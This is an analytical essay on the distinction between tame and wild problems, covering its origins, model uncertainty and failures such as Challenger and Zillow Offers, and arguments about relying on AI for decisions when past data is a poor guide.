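# Tame and wild problems, and whether the distinction should govern reliance on AI

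## What tame and wild problems are

A problem is tame when the people facing it know which variables matter, what outcomes can occur and what would count as success, and when these stay stable enough for a model built on past cases to keep working. A problem is wild when something that affects the outcome is new or changing in a way that no available model covers. The distinction draws on planning theory, economics and statistics. It has lately come up in debates about artificial intelligence (AI) because most AI systems learn from past cases, and people disagree about how much these systems can help when the past is a poor guide.

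Suppose a haulage company must decide this month in what order forty lorries should visit three hundred shops, and whether to build depots for driverless freight, which nobody yet sells in its region. For the routes, the company has addresses, road speeds, delivery windows and years of logs. Its managers can define a better plan as one with fewer miles and fewer late deliveries, a program can search for one, and by evening they know whether it worked. Jams and breakdowns happen, but the logs contain many examples of them.

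The depots pose a different kind of problem, though the calculations need not be any harder. Nobody has a record of customers in the region buying the service. Its price will depend on rivals who have not yet acted and on regulations that nobody has drafted, and the company's own investment may change what the rivals do. An analyst can still produce a numerical forecast, but it will rest on guesses about how such a market works, and it may be years before anyone can check them.

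### Where the words come from

"Tame" entered the planning literature as the opposite of "wicked". In *Dilemmas in a general theory of planning* (1973), Horst Rittel and Melvin Webber contrasted problems in mathematics, chess and puzzle-solving with problems of social policy, which they called wicked. Six years earlier, the systems theorist C. West Churchman had already used both words when he said that operations researchers had a duty to tell managers where their "solutions" had failed to tame a wicked problem.

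Rittel and Webber gave wicked problems ten properties. Three concern how people understand the problem. It has no definitive formulation, it can always be seen as a symptom of another problem, and people can explain it in many ways, which affects the remedies they consider sensible. Someone who blames street crime on too few police and someone who blames it on unemployment will look for solutions in different places. Four more properties concern the solutions. Planners cannot list them all, have no rule for when to stop looking, can call a solution better or worse but not true or false, and have no immediate or final test of it. The remaining three are that each wicked problem is essentially unique, that each attempt to solve it has consequences planners cannot undo, and that planners are answerable for those consequences and have no right to be wrong.

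Much of this stems from disagreement about values. Rittel and Webber argued that a pluralistic society has no undisputable public good and no objective definition of equity, so it makes little sense to call a policy optimal without severe qualifications. A problem can therefore be wicked even if its circumstances don't change. Two towns may fight for decades over which of them should host a waste incinerator while everyone agrees about how incinerators work. Later writers have used the term more loosely. The management paper *Wicked problems*, for instance, applies it to an environment of volatility and unpredictable forces, which is a different difficulty from disagreement about values. The Institute for Futures Studies' *The wicked, wicked problems* introduces work in which the philosophers Gustaf Arrhenius and Joe Roussos ask whether the concept's popularity hinders thinking about the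 future.

Economist Russ Roberts, host of the podcast EconTalk, introduced "wild" as a new opposite of "tame" in his 2022 book *Wild Problems*. His wild problems are major life decisions, such as whether to marry, whether to have children or where to live, and he holds that measurement and calculation cannot settle them. He considers beating traffic and developing a coronavirus vaccine tame. In a passage of the book reproduced in the blog post *Tame problems and wild problems* (2022), he explains that data, testable algorithms and repeatable experiments bring steady progress on such problems. He told The Hub in an interview that an app can find the way from Toronto to Detroit, but there is no app for deciding whether to go.

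Roberts's cases are distinctive because the choice changes the person who makes it. He told The Hub that people without children look at a minivan with horror, while parents wonder whether they can get a bigger one. He borrows a starker case from the philosopher L. A. Paul, in which a person must decide whether to become a vampire. Vampires report great happiness in surveys, but as Petrovich (2023) recounts, it is hard to say whether the present person's preferences or the future vampire's should count. More data of the ordinary kind does not obviously help. Arnold Kling, reviewing the book for Econlib, imagined a survey in which people in their thirties without children are happier on average than parents of the same age. Some of them may be happy because they can go skiing whenever they like, which matters little to a reader who does not ski, and the survey cannot show how any of them will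 feel at seventy.

### Stable structure and unmodelled dynamics

Neither contrast quite captures the haulage company's trouble with its depots. Its shareholders may all want profit, and the investment will not change who they are, but they lack a working account of how the market will behave. The broader sense of "wild", which is neither Rittel and Webber's nor Roberts's, describes this lack. It combines older ideas from the economist Frank Knight about uncertainty and the statistician Leonard Savage about small worlds with a good deal of later work on why models fail when conditions change.

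*AI Must Become Planet-Centered, Not Just Human-Centered* (2026) includes a closely related idea in its checklist for diagnosing wickedness, which builds on Rittel and Webber. One question on the checklist is whether anyone understands the causal structure of the system and can identify its variables, feedbacks and future dynamics. The answer is one of several factors that make a problem wicked, but it is central to whether a problem is "wild" in the broader sense.

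The word "available" matters in the definition because wildness is a relation between a problem and the models a decision-maker can get. *The Logic of Failure* (Dorner, 1990) describes experiments with Moro, a simulated system whose many variables affect one another. Participants could not observe some of them directly, such as the groundwater level, and the system kept changing whether or not anyone intervened. Dorner contrasted this with chess, where the board stays the same until a player moves. The system was wild for the participants but tame for its programmer, who had the rules. A problem can also stop being wild as knowledge accumulates.

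People also make problems tame by restating them, which is known as taming. According to *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* (2025), when developers apply AI to an ill-structured problem, a person usually simplifies it until only a well-structured problem remains, and the computer solves that one. The haulage company, for example, could replace "Should we enter this market?" with "How many depots would maximise our return if demand grew by 20 per cent a year?" A program can answer the new question exactly, but whether that answer bears on the original one depends on how the company arrived at the 20 per cent figure.

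### Four properties that the label merges

Writers tend to use "wild" and similar words for several things at once. For example, MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *Calibrate AI Use to the Decision at Hand* divides decisions into narrow ones, with clear objectives, available data and quickly measurable results, and wide ones, with contested goals and incomplete information. This division may be useful to managers, but the features in each group don't necessarily occur together. Johnson, Karimi and colleagues (2024) are more careful. In *Imagining and building wise machines*, they list seven separate ways a problem can resist analysis and allow that a problem may do so in only one of them.

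For decisions about whether to trust a model, four properties are worth keeping apart. Unknown or changing dynamics are the core of wildness: the relations that produce the outcome are ones that nobody has modelled, or they are shifting. Outcomes may also resist listing, so that the decision-maker cannot write down everything that might happen, let alone attach odds to it. Goals can be contested, or simply vague. *Do we have the knowledge we need?* (2026) contrasts finding the cheapest vendor, which anyone can measure, with improving workers' health, which first needs someone to say what it means. And feedback can come slowly or never, which leaves people unable to learn from their errors. (Psychologists sort learning environments into "kind" and "wicked" largely by the quality of feedback, a separate use of Rittel and Webber's word.)

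| Problem | Unknown or changing dynamics | Outcomes that nobody can list | Contested goals | Slow or missing feedback |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Routing lorries | Rarely | No | No | No, results arrive the same day |
| Credit scoring | In a recession or after a change in lending rules | No, the borrower repays or defaults | Partly, where profit and fairness pull apart | Yes, and none at all on applicants whom the lender refuses |
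| Hiring | Some, as the job itself changes | Partly | Often, since managers disagree about what a good employee is | Yes, and none on rejected candidates |
| A new pandemic | Yes, above all in the first months | Partly, since the social effects are open-ended | Yes, for instance over school closures | Mixed: case counts in days, long-term harm in years |
| Having a child | Stable across a population, new to the parent | Yes | Within one person, whose own goals will change | Yes, and no view of the life not chosen |

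Reasonable people would fill some of these cells differently, but the unevenness would remain. Credit scoring has a short list of outcomes but terrible feedback. A new pandemic provides at least some fast feedback, but nobody understands its dynamics at the start. It also contains tame problems, if Roberts is right about the vaccine. Having a child, his leading example, is a poor example of unmodelled dynamics in the ordinary sense, because demographers and paediatricians know a great deal about what happens to parents and children. His point is about what the change means to the person who undergoes it.

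The separation matters because the properties call for different responses. If a board disagrees about its goals, a vote might end the disagreement, but a better forecast will not. If feedback is slow, the board can look for earlier signs of success. Uncertainty does not always prevent a good decision. *Defining the analytical complexity of decision problems under uncertainty* reports that many decision problems have properties that permit a solution despite uncertainty, such as a small number of possible actions or a reversible choice. The haulage company might rent one depot for a year. It would still have no model of the market, but it could leave the depot when the year ended if the choice proved wrong.

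### Difficult problems can be tame

Chess is the standard example of a difficult but tame problem. The rules do not change during play, both players see the whole board, and nobody disputes what counts as checkmate. *Some things to know about achieving artificial general intelligence* classes chess and Go as well-structured, formal problems with perfect information. No machine can examine every possible game, which makes the search "computationally explosive", the last of the seven kinds of intractability that Johnson and colleagues list. But this difficulty is a shortage of computing power. Because the rules are fixed, a program can play itself millions of times under the same rules that will govern its next game.

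The podcast Historically Thinking's *Wild Problems* (2023) offers a more practical example of a tame problem, lengthening the battery life of a mobile phone. Engineers may spend years on it, but they know all along what they are trying to measure. A wild problem in Roberts's sense, by contrast, may take no effort to decide. In his review, *Wild Problems* in The Independent Review (2023), Michael Munger imagines a student with offers from Stanford and Chicago who flips a coin. The choice takes a second, but getting to Chicago then requires packing and finding a route, which a coin flip can't help with. Munger also notes that Roberts never strictly defines wild problems, but defines tame ones and treats the rest as wild. On Munger's reading, the distinction depends on whether the objectives are clear and whether the chooser can tell success from failure.

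A problem can be unpredictable without being wild. Johnson and colleagues count chaos, an extreme sensitivity to starting conditions, as a separate kind of intractability. Weather is chaotic, so small measurement errors grow until a forecast for a date months away is worthless. Yet meteorologists know the physics, which doesn't change, and they can test their stated odds of rain against thousands of past days. A company planning around next week's weather therefore has a model that covers what matters, including how uncertain the forecast is.

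### Risk, uncertainty and small worlds

In *Risk, Uncertainty and Profit* (1921), Knight distinguished between odds that people can measure, which he called risk, and odds that they cannot, which he called uncertainty. A champagne maker cannot say which bottles will burst, but knows from long experience roughly what share will, and can treat the loss as an ordinary cost of production. A manufacturer deciding whether to enlarge a factory faces uncertainty, because the situation is too nearly unique for anyone to collect similar cases and count how they turned out. The manufacturer may have an opinion about the odds, and may even be right, but has no well-founded way to measure them.

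Modern summaries often go further. La Nación's *La inteligencia de no saber y el aprendizaje* describes genuine uncertainty as the condition in which even the list of possible events is missing. But the possible events can be known even when their probabilities are not, as in a toy problem from *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026). A player faces a machine with two levers, and each pull pays either 1 or 0. Before every pull, a mechanism the player cannot inspect resets each lever's chance of winning, to between 0.3 and 0.7 on the first and between 0.4 and 0.8 on the second. Past pulls give no useful information about the next one. A player who wants the best guaranteed chance of winning should always pull the second lever, whose chance of winning is never below 0.4, even after a long run of wins on the first.

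The player in this game can list every outcome, knows the goal and gets feedback at once, but cannot know the dynamics. At least one of the four properties can therefore occur alone. The game is also easier than most business decisions because the player knows the limits within which the probabilities can change, whereas the haulage company does not know the upper and lower bounds on demand for driverless freight.

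Savage approached the same territory through the theory of rational choice. In *The Foundations of Statistics* (1954) a decision-maker lists the possible states of the world, gives each state *s* a probability *p(s)*, and puts a value *u(a, s)* on what would follow from taking act *a* in that state. The best act is the one with the largest expected value:

Σ *p(s)* × *u(a, s)*, summed over all the states.

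Savage's example is a cook who has broken five good eggs into a bowl and holds a sixth that may be rotten. The cook can break it into the bowl, break it into a saucer first, or throw it away. Since the egg is either good or rotten, these three acts have six possible consequences, which cover everything that matters, and the calculation is easy. Savage called such a setting a small world. *Trust Hinders Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2026) recounts that he thought it "ridiculous" to apply the method outside one. The paper also distinguishes an intermediate condition, ambiguity, in which the probabilities are unknown but knowable in principle. For example, the chance of drawing a red ball from an urn of red and black balls is unknown if no one has counted them, but counting would reveal it.

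The haulage company can always add "something else" to its list of states and give it a probability of, say, 10 per cent, but to finish the calculation it must also say what each act would be worth in that state. It cannot do that without some idea of what the "something else" is. A guess would let it finish the calculation, but the result would depend a good deal on the guess.

### Distribution shift and structural breaks

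Statisticians call it distribution shift when the cases a model is used on differ from the cases it was built on. William Fauriat gives a medical example in *The frame problem in quantitative practice* (2026). Researchers build a model that predicts how patients will fare, and it passes its tests on similar groups. A hospital then uses it on people whose disease is more or less severe than in the original group, perhaps because the hospital has begun to serve a different area. The predictions get worse, even though the model has not changed.

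A structural break is a change in the process that generates the outcomes, after which relations learned from the past no longer hold. La Nación gives the example of a restaurant that disappoints five times in a row, perhaps because the cook has left. The diner must decide whether the bad meals were bad luck or a reason to give up an old opinion of the restaurant. If a good kitchen has an off night one time in ten, and the off nights are independent, one bad meal is weak evidence of a change, but five in a row would happen by chance once in 100,000 runs of five.

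A predictive model learns Pr(*Y* | *X*), the chance of an outcome *Y* given facts *X*. When the hospital serves a new area, the mix of *X* changes. The learned relation may still be right for each type of patient, though the model may have seen too few patients of some types to learn it well. When the cook leaves, the relation between the restaurant's name and a good dinner changes. "Distribution shift" in its wide sense covers both events. Neither makes a problem wild if someone has anticipated and modelled it. For example, Christmas traffic differs greatly from February traffic, but routing software with data from several Decembers handles it well enough.

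### What a model's error bars cover

Forecasters usually attach a range to their figures, but the range covers only part of the uncertainty. Every model has a frame, the set of variables, outcomes and assumptions it uses, and its error bars describe the uncertainty that remains once the frame is fixed. Fauriat's central claim is that whatever falls outside the frame does not appear at all, even as wider error bars.

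Suppose the haulage company's logs show that 400 trips from the yard to one shop took 52 minutes on average, with a standard deviation of 6 minutes. If the times follow a bell curve, about 95 per cent of future trips should take between 40 and 64 minutes. Then the council closes a bridge and the trip takes 95 minutes. That is more than seven standard deviations above the average, and the bell curve gives a trip that long a probability of less than one in a trillion. Bridges close far more often than that, but the model doesn't account for closures. Its figure is the probability of such a trip if the roads stay as they were.

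Let *F* stand for "the assumptions of the frame hold". The chance of any outcome *Y* is then

Pr(*Y*) = Pr(*Y* | *F*) × Pr(*F*) + Pr(*Y* | not *F*) × Pr(not *F*).

The error bars come from Pr(*Y* | *F*) alone. To calculate the second half of the equation, the company would need to know how likely its assumptions are to fail and what would happen if they did. The 400 trips provide no information about either, because the bridge was open for all of them. Four times as many trips would halve the error in the estimated average, from 0.3 minutes to 0.15, but the company still couldn't calculate the second half.

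More data can even make matters worse. Fauriat retells a story, which goes back to Bertrand Russell, of a bird that expects food every morning because food has always come. Laplace's rule of succession, a standard formula for such runs, puts the chance of another feeding after *n* in a row at (*n* + 1)/(*n* + 2), which is 99.7 per cent after 300 mornings. The bird is most confident on the day the farmer kills it, though its calculation is correct given what it has seen.

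The more sophisticated tools have the same limit. Sensitivity analysis varies only the inputs that the analyst chose to include. Averaging over several models covers only the models that someone listed. Conformal prediction, which puts guaranteed ranges around the output of almost any model, keeps its guarantee only while new cases resemble the ones used to set the ranges. Fauriat calls the uncertainty that all these tools miss "ontological", and separates it from chance variation and from ignorance that further measurement could reduce. He counts as an example the failure of risk models before 2008 to produce any scenario in which mortgages across distant regions defaulted together.

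Fauriat's paper synthesizes older literature and reports no new experiment. He discloses that a language model generated its prose from material he selected. His narrow claim about error bars needs no experiment, since it follows from how analysts calculate them. His wider claim, that a reasoning system cannot audit its own frame from the inside, deserves more caution. In his medical example, the hospital could compare the severity of its new patients' conditions with that of the original group, and an alarm on that variable would have caught the shift early. Fauriat could correctly answer that somebody first had to think of recording severity. Monitoring generally catches departures only in what someone has chosen to measure, and usually after they have begun.

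## Do organisations treat wild problems as tame?

Writers who think that organisations routinely mistake wild problems for tame ones usually argue from incentives. Put as a series of steps, the argument is:

1. Organisations reward work that staff can measure, defend to others and delegate.
2. Staff can do all three with tame problems, and seldom with wild ones.
3. So they restate wild problems as tame ones.
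4. In time, the people who act on the answer forget that anyone restated the question.

Every model leaves things out, but most of the harm comes from forgetting what was left out. A board that remembers what is missing can allow for it. If the haulage company's directors know that the 20 per cent growth figure was a guess, they may rent one depot instead of building six. They are in trouble if the figure is still in the budget a year later and nobody can say where it came from.

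Organisations don't inevitably restate wild problems as tame ones. People also suffer for being wrong, so a firm that loses money on a bad simplification has a reason to be more careful next time. The argument that organisations treat wild problems as tame is therefore most convincing where results arrive after the people who simplified the problem have changed jobs.

### How people tame a problem

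Conklin's *Wicked Problems and Social Complexity* (2005) lists six ways organisations tame wicked problems. He uses "wicked" in Rittel and Webber's sense, but most of the six would apply equally to a problem that is wild because its dynamics are unknown.

People can fix the definition of a problem early. In Conklin's example, officials who want to reduce violence in schools may decide that their problem is how to install metal detectors at every entrance, and then resist reopening the question. Fixing a definition can be sensible, because nobody can finish a project whose aim changes every week. But people know least about an unfamiliar problem at the start. In a 1980s experiment that Conklin describes, experienced circuit designers who had never worked on lifts thought aloud while designing a lift control system. They jumped to possible solutions before settling on a definition of the problem,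 found difficulties, and were still revising their idea of it at the end. The experiment did not test whether an early definition leads to worse designs.

Organisations can also substitute a measure for the goal. The same officials might count deaths and injuries on school property, and the count could fall to zero while fights move to the street outside. Such a proxy may work well for years before it fails. The haulage company's customer enquiries, for example, might be a decent guide to demand until it starts advertising and people enquire out of curiosity.

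A third way to treat a wild problem as tame is to reuse a tool that worked before. Conklin describes this as casting the problem as "just like" an old one and ignoring evidence that complicates the picture. The haulage company already owns a good routing program and could easily use it to choose depot sites from today's deliveries. But the program would find the best sites for today's customers, who may not be the ones who want driverless freight.

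Finally, managers may want a number to protect them from blame. Techistential, a foresight consultancy, writes in an article for the executive-education provider Duke CE that leaders risk their careers when they make a bad decision themselves, but can blame the vendor when an algorithm makes it. Consultants' forecasts served the same purpose long before AI. But a demand for accountability can also improve decisions, because outsiders can check a written calculation.

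Conklin adds that hierarchies encourage this, because a manager whose job is to give subordinates a solution has a reason to deny that a problem has no solution. That seems plausible, but he supports it only with examples from his own experience and a reference to the management theorist Chris Argyris, and gives no count of how often it happens.

### Churchman's moral objection

Churchman made a more serious complaint in his 1967 editorial *Wicked problems*. He was writing for practitioners of operations research, which uses mathematics to guide decisions in organisations. Following Rittel, he described how they "carve off" a piece of a wicked problem, find a workable solution to it and leave a manager to deal with the rest. He thought this hid the problem's danger without removing it, so the manager may take a dangerous situation for a safe one.

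From this he concluded that it is morally wrong to tame part of a wicked problem without taming the whole. He knew that management scientists would find this ridiculous, since their teachers had told them to take on only feasible problems. Their natural defence is that an analyst who tells the manager exactly what the model omits has deceived nobody.

Churchman suspected this defence was weak. A large computer program and months of expensive data collection give the impression that the analysts have dealt with most of the problem, even when the report includes a caveat. He ended by asking whether "informing" the manager means protecting oneself legally or reaching a mutual understanding of what remains untamed.

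Taken literally, the principle would forbid almost all useful analysis. An epidemiologist who estimates how many hospital beds a city will need has tamed only part of a pandemic, but the estimate still helps the city. Churchman was right about the caveat, though, because people read a warning once and then keep getting figures from the model for years. I would not blame this on dishonest analysts.

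### Three failures

#### Bank risk models before 2008

Before the financial crisis, banks held large amounts of securities built from thousands of home loans. These were supposed to be safe because the loans came from many places, and a slump in Florida need not hurt borrowers in Ohio. Suppose four regional pools of loans each have a 10 per cent chance of serious losses. The chance that all four have serious losses is 1 in 10,000 if the pools are independent, but 1 in 10 if they always suffer those losses at the same time.

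The assumption of near-independence failed. In *The Signal and the Noise* (2012), Nate Silver reports that the rating agency Standard & Poor's gave its top-rated collateralised debt obligations, a complex type of these securities, a 0.12 per cent chance of default within five years. About 28 per cent defaulted, more than 200 times the predicted rate. In August 2007 Goldman Sachs's finance chief, David Viniar, said the bank was seeing moves of 25 standard deviations several days in a row. If such moves followed a bell curve, not even one such day would be expected in the life of the universe.

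Fauriat's claim that the models never produced a scenario of joint default is too strong for some models. The Gaussian copula, a widely used formula, had a setting for how closely defaults moved together, and a higher value would have produced that scenario. Analysts could have learned from the American Depression or from Japan in the 1990s that house prices can fall across a whole country. To that extent, they had a tame problem and modelled it badly. Other parts of the problem were wilder. Lenders had begun to sell their loans on and to accept borrowers they would once have refused, so old default rates described a different group of people.

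#### The Challenger launch

The space shuttle Challenger broke apart 73 seconds after launch on 28 January 1986, killing all seven people aboard. Rubber O-rings had failed to seal a joint in one of its booster rockets in the cold. The coldest previous launch had been at 53°F (12°C), and forecasters had predicted below-freezing temperatures for that morning.

According to the presidential commission that investigated the Challenger accident, engineers at Morton Thiokol, which made the boosters, advised NASA the night before not to launch below 53°F. NASA managers challenged the advice and Thiokol's managers withdrew it. One engineer, Roger Boisjoly, told the commission that he had been unable to quantify his concern. The preference for a defensible figure led managers to treat the lack of data on cold launches as a reason to proceed with one.

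The mistake was to assume that O-rings which had survived earlier flights, sometimes with damage, would also seal at temperatures about 20 degrees colder. Fauriat says that the analysis gave too little prominence to temperatures outside the tested range. But the engineers spent the evening arguing about temperature. Their reasoning was flawed because they compared only the flights with damaged rings, which showed no clear pattern. When the commission added the flights without ring damage, it found damage on all four launches below 65°F and on only three of the twenty warmer ones.

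Siddhartha Dalal, Edward Fowlkes and Bruce Hoadley later used the data available before the launch to estimate the chance of a catastrophic O-ring failure. They put it at at least 13 per cent at 31°F and about 2 per cent at 60°F. The first figure is rough because it depends on extending a curve well beyond the data, but it was enough to justify waiting for a warmer day. Challenger looks mostly like a tame problem that people mishandled, with some real uncertainty about how rubber behaves in the cold.

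#### Zillow Offers

Zillow, an American property website, began buying houses in 2018 to repair and resell them. Its chief executive, Rich Barton, said the business depended on forecasting house prices accurately three to six months ahead (quoted in Fortune, 2021). Michigan Public (2021) reported that the company bought 9,680 houses in the third quarter of 2021 and sold only 3,032. In November, Zillow Group (2021) said it would close the house-buying business and cut about a quarter of its workforce. It wrote down the value of its houses by about $304 million and expected to lose another $240 million to $265 million in the next quarter.

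On Zillow Group's third-quarter 2021 earnings call, Barton said the company had aimed to stay within 2 percentage points of breaking even. It made 5.76 per cent in the second quarter and expected to lose between 5 and 7 per cent in the fourth. On a $300,000 house, that would be a gain of about $17,000 followed by a loss of $15,000 to $21,000.

The company wrongly assumed that its forecasting errors would remain small across its whole stock of houses. If it misjudges each house by about 5 per cent, and the errors are independent, the average error over 10,000 houses is only about 0.05 per cent. But if the whole market moves 5 per cent away from the forecast, buying more houses does not reduce the error. Shortages of renovation workers made the problem worse by delaying sales, so the company had to forecast prices further ahead.

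Barton blamed unpredictable prices, but investors who sued the company give a different account. *Jaeger v. Zillow Group, Inc* (2024) recounts their allegation that Zillow had fallen behind its competitors and started "Project Ketchup" to buy houses faster. They say managers in this programme raised the algorithm's offers by as much as 7 per cent. That would have been more than three times the company's margin for error, and the fault would lie with the managers who overrode the model. The Ninth Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court, upheld the investors' right to sue as a group, and Zillow Group (2026) has petitioned the Supreme Court. Neither ruling decided whether the allegations are true.

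Both sides have an interest in their version, but overpaying cannot explain the unexpectedly large gain in the second quarter, so the market must have surprised Zillow at least once. Predicting house prices during the pandemic was probably a wild problem, and the alleged overrides would have made a risky position worse. Zillow does not fit the last step of the incentive argument very well, because it had published its margin for error, noticed when results fell outside it, and stopped. Barton said he could have blamed exceptional events and adjusted the models, but thought it naive to expect no more such events.

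### Why AI might make taming more tempting

*The Reasoning Under Uncertainty Trap* (Pilditch, 2024) applies the argument about incentives to large language models (LLMs), the systems behind chatbots. It starts from the premises that people are bad at reasoning about large, uncertain problems, that organisations increasingly want LLMs to help them do it, and that there is little evidence LLMs do it well.

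Pilditch's explanation for the demand is persuasive. Organisations want effective decisions, but they also care about cost, speed, disruption, accountability and reputation. Researchers have built tools that help intelligence analysts break a problem into parts and combine uncertain evidence, but the analysts need training and may have to reorganise how they work together. A chatbot takes much less effort to use and writes convincingly. Pilditch therefore expects organisations to adopt it even where nobody has shown that it improves their judgement. He makes an exception for businesses such as insurance, where inaccurate estimates soon threaten the company's survival.

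The "trap" is that mistakes may encourage further use of AI tools. People who want help because a problem is obscure will also find it hard to judge the help they get. If they don't notice errors, they trust the tool more and check it less, and other organisations copy them because they seem to have succeeded.

Pilditch also uses a misleading calculation to argue that such problems overwhelm any computer. He takes three variables with ten possible states each and arrives at 10¹²⁰ possible worlds, which a machine performing 10¹⁸ operations a second would need about 3 × 10⁹⁴ years to examine. But three such variables have only 10 × 10 × 10 = 1,000 combinations, as his own general formula implies. The larger number appears to count every conceivable set of rules connecting the variables, and no analyst needs to try them all. His more important point, that a faster computer doesn't help if the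 model omits a variable nobody knows matters, does not depend on this calculation. He also accepts that a tool could make mistakes and still do better than people.

The evidence for growing demand is weaker. Pilditch cites surveys from 2023 in which 25 per cent of senior executives used AI tools at work, but only 5 per cent of senior users reported using LLMs for forecasting. These figures are weak evidence of how organisations choose which decisions to give to AI in 2026. The 25 per cent figure also does not distinguish executives who ask a chatbot to edit a strategy memo from those who ask it to choose the strategy. His evidence on performance includes a test in which GPT-4 forecast less accurately than people, and developers have since released several newer generations of models.

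The Duke CE article makes the bolder claim that most failures of AI in business are category errors, in which organisations give AI decisions it is poorly suited to make and neglect those at which it excels. This might be true, but the article neither counts failures nor names an organisation whose AI failed for this reason. Its main example of a failed forecast is post-pandemic inflation, which human economists failed to foresee using their own models. To support "most", someone would have to examine many failed projects and separate those caused by giving AI unsuitable decisions from those caused by bad data, poor software or staff who never used the system.

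### What a list of failures leaves out

The three cases are famous because they ended in disaster, so they cannot show how often taming goes wrong. Suppose firms face 1,000 wild decisions, treat 800 of them as tame, and get 10 per cent wrong whichever approach they take. An investigator who studied only the failures would find taming in 80 of the 100, even though it did not make failure more likely.

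Hindsight also makes it harder to tell whether an organisation treated a wild problem as tame. After a model fails, one can always find something it left out and conclude that the problem was wild. If the failure is the only evidence of wildness, the claim that models fail on wild problems becomes true by definition. Hindsight can also make a warning look more obvious than it was, which is a risk in judging the Challenger engineers.

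Some attempts to turn a wild problem into a tame one have worked very well. From the 1950s, American lenders began to replace loan officers' impressions of applicants with credit scores. This changed the question from whether an applicant could be trusted to the narrower one of how often borrowers with similar records had repaid. Lenders observe millions of repayments, so they can test and update the scores. The scores leave out a good deal, including fairness, and a recession can make them less reliable, but they are useful for a decision lenders make every day. The crisis of 2008 involved a harder question about how many borrowers would default together.

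Aviation checklists work even though they tame only part of a problem. After a prototype Boeing bomber crashed in 1935 because its crew had left the controls locked, pilots began to use written lists of steps before take-off. The lists cover known steps that people forget. They do not cover every storm or failed engine, and sensible pilots know this. Partial taming can be safe when the person in charge still knows which part is left, which seems to be a good reply to Churchman.

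Conklin claims that taming a wicked problem always fails in the long run, but his own examples suggest otherwise. He says that landing a man on the moon had many wicked elements, yet the goal stayed fixed and everyone could tell whether the astronauts had returned. That stable definition presumably helped. He also recalls a corporation that debated two strategies for so long that the one it chose was no longer viable, so refusing to simplify can also do harm.

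A fair test would start with several hundred decisions from ordinary business and government whose results nobody yet knows. Independent judges would rate how well anyone understands the dynamics of each, and researchers would record how the organisation restated the question and what its analysts warned about. Six months later, the researchers would ask the people in charge which assumptions the answer depended on. This would directly measure what they had forgotten, which none of the three cases does.

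The researchers would then need to compare the results of similarly wild decisions, some that organisations had tamed and others that they had handled by judgement, small trials or delay. The incentive argument would have strong support if managers usually forgot the assumptions and the tamed decisions turned out worse. If managers remembered the assumptions, or if the other approaches did no better, organisations might be simplifying wild problems for the good reason that they have to decide something.

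## The case against relying on AI for wild problems

Even an organisation with good reasons to simplify a wild problem might be wrong to give it to an AI system. Critics offer three arguments for this, based on the limits of past data, the unpredictability of people who respond to one another, and the question of who may settle a disagreement about goals. Each argument needs its own reply. For example, a system that could reason well beyond its data would still have no right to decide which of two towns should host an incinerator.

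### Learning from past data

Management scholars Teppo Felin and Matthias Holweg, in *Theory Is All You Need* (2024), argue that people can hold a useful belief before any data support it, and then go out and produce the data. AI systems, in their view, can only process the data they already have. Applied to wild problems, the argument is:

1. An AI system's answers come from patterns in past data.
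2. In a wild problem, something that matters to the outcome is missing from past data or has changed since.
3. Deciding well then takes a belief that goes beyond the data, and a theory of cause and effect that suggests what to try.
4. People can form such beliefs and theories, and AI systems cannot.
5. So people should not rely on AI systems to decide wild problems.

Premise 2 follows from the definition of a wild problem, but showing that a particular problem is wild takes evidence. Premises 1, 3 and 4 are empirical.

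Felin and Holweg's main example is the invention of the aeroplane. Wilbur and Orville Wright flew in December 1903, although a careful person around 1900 had good reasons to think powered flight impossible. The scientist Joseph LeConte had pointed out in 1888 that no flying bird weighs more than 50 pounds (23 kg), so a machine carrying a person seemed far too heavy. The German aviation pioneer Otto Lilienthal died after a glider crash in 1896. In October 1903, just after Samuel Langley's machine failed, the New York Times estimated that success would take one to ten million years.

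Felin and Holweg call the gap between the Wright brothers' belief and the existing evidence a "data-belief asymmetry", and they trace how it led to new evidence. Because the Wrights thought flight was possible, they asked why earlier machines had failed instead of counting the failures. They watched how birds hold their wings when they turn, rather than looking at what birds weigh, as LeConte had. They divided the task into lift, propulsion and steering. Guided by a theory of what to measure, they built a wind tunnel to work on lift, tested wings of different shapes, and obtained measurements nobody had before, which showed that some of Lilienthal's figures were too high.

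Felin and Holweg imagine a language model trained on everything written by 1633, the year Galileo was tried for holding that the Earth goes round the Sun. Nearly all the texts would put the Earth at the centre, so Felin and Holweg expect the model to repeat the majority view and call Galileo deluded.

These examples support premise 3 better than premise 4. LeConte and the judges who condemned Galileo were people, and they stayed with the majority too. If learning from the past prevents good decisions about wild problems, it prevents most people from making them. Felin and Holweg could answer that at least some people escape the limitation. But they concede that they selected their example "opportunistically", and that it is hard to tell in advance whether a belief is delusional or ahead of its time. A board listening to a confident director doesn't know whether the director is another Wilbur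 Wright or more like the many inventors whose machines never flew.

They also go too far in claiming that no rational Bayesian, meaning someone who adjusts beliefs in proportion to the evidence, should have believed in flight. Even a sceptic could have had reason to experiment. If the chance of success was 1 in 100, a season of tests cost $1,000, and a working aeroplane would be worth $1 million, the expected gain was $10,000, ten times the cost. A program can do that calculation as well as a person can, but it is harder to come up with the idea of testing in a wind tunnel.

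In *Does AI Prediction Scale to Decision Making?*, Felin and Sako apply the idea to business. Airbnb's founders had no data showing that travellers would sleep in strangers' homes, and experienced investors dismissed the plan. The founders guessed that a ratings system would create enough trust, and tried it. Felin and Sako also cite research by Maxime Bonelli, who found that venture capitalists using AI favour start-ups that resemble earlier ones and are less likely to become major successes. Bonelli's finding is better evidence than the Airbnb story because it covers many investments. It does not show that using AI lowers investors' returns, since a fund could miss a few big winners and still do well if it avoided more failures.

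### Complex algorithms in unstable conditions

In *Psychological AI*, psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer (2023) presents measurements of how past data can mislead. His "stable-world principle" holds that complex algorithms work best in well-defined, stable situations with large amounts of data. He argues that when a situation can change unexpectedly, it may be better to ignore most of the past. Suppose one local child has had an accident in the river over the years and a dozen have fallen out of trees, but yesterday a crocodile ate a neighbour's child in the river. The totals still make the river look safer, but a sensible parent would rather let their child play in the trees.

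His main example is Google Flu Trends, which used Google searches to estimate how many doctor visits were for flu. Engineers selected 45 variables from 50 million search queries and trained the system on data from 2003 to 2007. The system had picked up the pattern that flu peaks in winter, so when swine flu arrived in the spring of 2009, its estimates were too low for months. In response, the engineers raised the number of variables to about 160. The new version overestimated flu in 100 of the 108 weeks between August 2011 and September 2013, and Google eventually shut it down.

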